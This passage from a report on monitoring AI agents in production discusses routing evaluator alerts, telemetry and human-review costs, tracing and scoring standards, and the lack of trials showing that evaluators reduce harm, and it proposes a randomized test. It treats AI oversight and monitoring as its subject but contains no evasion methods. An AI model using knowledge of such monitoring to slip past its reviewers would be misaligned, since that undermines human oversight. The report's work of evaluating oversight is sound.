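The shop could avoid this by deciding who handles each kind of alert before it turns the evaluator on. Customer service could handle false statements about orders, since its staff know the policy and can write to the customer. Engineers could handle missing or broken traces. Bias alerts should go to someone who can suspend the agent's decisions, and in a hiring system that person is unlikely to be an engineer. Splunk surveyed only IT and engineering staff, so its figures don't show how many customer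 service or personnel departments have taken on this kind of work.

### What monitoring costs

Storing the records can be expensive. In Splunk's survey, 57% said observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored, and Pogorelec reports that half had received a surprise bill for telemetry that year. *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026) quotes Splunk's general manager, Kamal Hathi, as saying that an agent in production produces four to five times more telemetry. The 57% figure is for monitoring all software, so agents account for only part of the cost.

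Of the 300 IT leaders surveyed for Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), 78% had increased their spending on observability over the past year. Almost all of them saw some value in it, but 36% could not yet put a clear number on that value.

For an agent like the shop's, though, the largest cost would probably be people's time. Suppose it has 10,000 runs a day at 1.4 cents each, an evaluator that costs as much per run as AgentPex, and 650 alerts that take four minutes each to review:

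| | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Running the agent | $140 |
| Scoring every run | $190 |
| Reviewing the alerts at $60 an hour | $2,600 |

Human review makes up almost nine tenths of this total, which excludes storage. A cheaper judge would save the shop at most $190 a day, while lowering the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% at the same detection rate would save almost $1,200 a day.

Some of the human work is also new. Pogorelec describes a "verification tax", the time engineers spend double-checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer. In Splunk's survey, most respondents said agents helped them find problems sooner, but 14% said recovery had slowed since agents arrived.

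Firms also have to pay to recalibrate the evaluator each time they rebuild their agent software. Cleanlab found that 70% of regulated firms with live agents rebuild it at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated ones. Estimating the false-alarm rate precisely requires labelling 1,800 good outputs, which takes 300 hours at ten minutes each. Four rounds a year would cost $72,000 at the same hourly rate.

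### Standards

Of these practices, tracing is the closest to having a technical standard. OpenTelemetry's field names for generative AI are still in development, but the project as a whole is well established. APMdigest describes a survey of 1,363 engineers and technology leaders in which 50% used OpenTelemetry to trace software in general. A firm that already uses it this way can add its agents to a system its engineers know.

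Standards for hallucination scoring define how to store a score but not what it means. OpenTelemetry has a field for the result, but there is no common rule for whether a poor choice of tool counts as a hallucination or what detection rate an evaluator should reach. Two products can therefore report the same faithfulness score of 0.9 for the same agent while measuring different things.

Bias monitoring has the oldest standard of the four practices, the four-fifths guideline for selection ratios. But the guideline provides no way to compare the advice that a customer-service agent gives to different groups.

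The law on human supervision is ahead of technical practice. The coming rules in Colorado and the EU require human review or oversight for some uses, but they set no limit on how many alerts one person handles and no minimum number of planted errors a reviewer should catch. A firm could therefore comply even if its reviewer is exhausted and approves everything.

### Whether any of it reduces harm

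No study described here compares the errors that reached real users with and without an evaluator agent, either before and after a firm introduced one or in a controlled trial. The published experiments separately measure how often judges recognise bad outputs, how much better models answer questions about a trace when it is well organised, and how often people accept a computer's wrong suggestion. Multiplying such rates together gives a firm only a forecast of the errors that will reach users.

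Wang and colleagues came closest by letting a detector interrupt an agent midway. This reduced unsafe operations, but only in a simulation with planted faults and automatic repairs.

Surveys can't fill the gap, as one by the communications company Sinch illustrates. In *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% of 2,527 senior decision-makers said their organisation had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after release. The figure was 81% among those with the most mature governance. Firms with better oversight may discover more failures, run more agents, or have tightened their rules after something went wrong, so the higher figure doesn't show that governance makes agents worse. In 16% of cases, one reason for the withdrawal was that the firm could not diagnose the problem, and better traces might have helped.

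A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead in the same way, because a firm that starts looking for errors will find more of them. Suppose the shop used to learn of five false answers a month from complaints. Its new evaluator raises 160 correct alerts a day, so the shop now records about 4,800 a month. A chart of recorded errors would show a sharp rise even though the agent has not changed. If the shop counted complaints instead and they fell, an update to the agent in the same month, rather than the monitoring, could easily account for the whole drop.

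The shop could run a fair test by randomly assigning conversations to two groups. In the first, a reviewer would see each flagged reply before the customer does. In the second, the evaluator would score the replies, but nobody would act on the scores. Simple payment rules would protect customers in both groups. People who do not know which group a conversation came from would then read a random sample from each and count the errors that reached customers.

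At the rates used so far, a large firm could staff the test. If 2% of replies are bad, the evaluator catches 80% of them and reviewers fix 90% of those, the error rate in the first group falls to 0.56%. Reviewers also introduce some errors. If they wrongly change 5% of the good replies that the evaluator flags, this adds about 0.25 percentage points and brings the total to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 0.8%, the shop needs to check about 1,500 conversations from each group. At ten minutes each, this takes 500 hours.

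If tired reviewers fix only half of the bad replies they see, the error rate falls only to 1.4%. The shop would then need about 8,600 conversations from each group and almost 2,900 hours. That is too much for a small shop, but a vendor could pool data from many customers and publish the result. Until someone does, the case for evaluator agents rests on their ability to find errors in tests and on the reasonable assumption that people will correct at least some of the errors they are shown.

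The table below rates each practice on the four senses of maturity.

| Practice | On sale | In use | Standard | Shown to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Yes | 62% trace individual steps in LangChain's survey | Shared field names, unfinished | No direct test |
| Hallucination scoring | Yes, some of it in beta | 37% evaluate live runs for any kind of fault in the same survey | Format for scores, no agreed definition or minimum accuracy | Finds errors in tests, effect on customers unknown |
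| Bias monitoring | Audits, or tests that firms build themselves | No survey figure | Selection ratio for hiring, little for other uses | Finds gaps in tests, effect on decisions unknown |
| Supervisor alerts | Yes | Human checking is common, no figure for alerts | Legal duties for some uses, no measure of performance | No test with supervisors of live agents |
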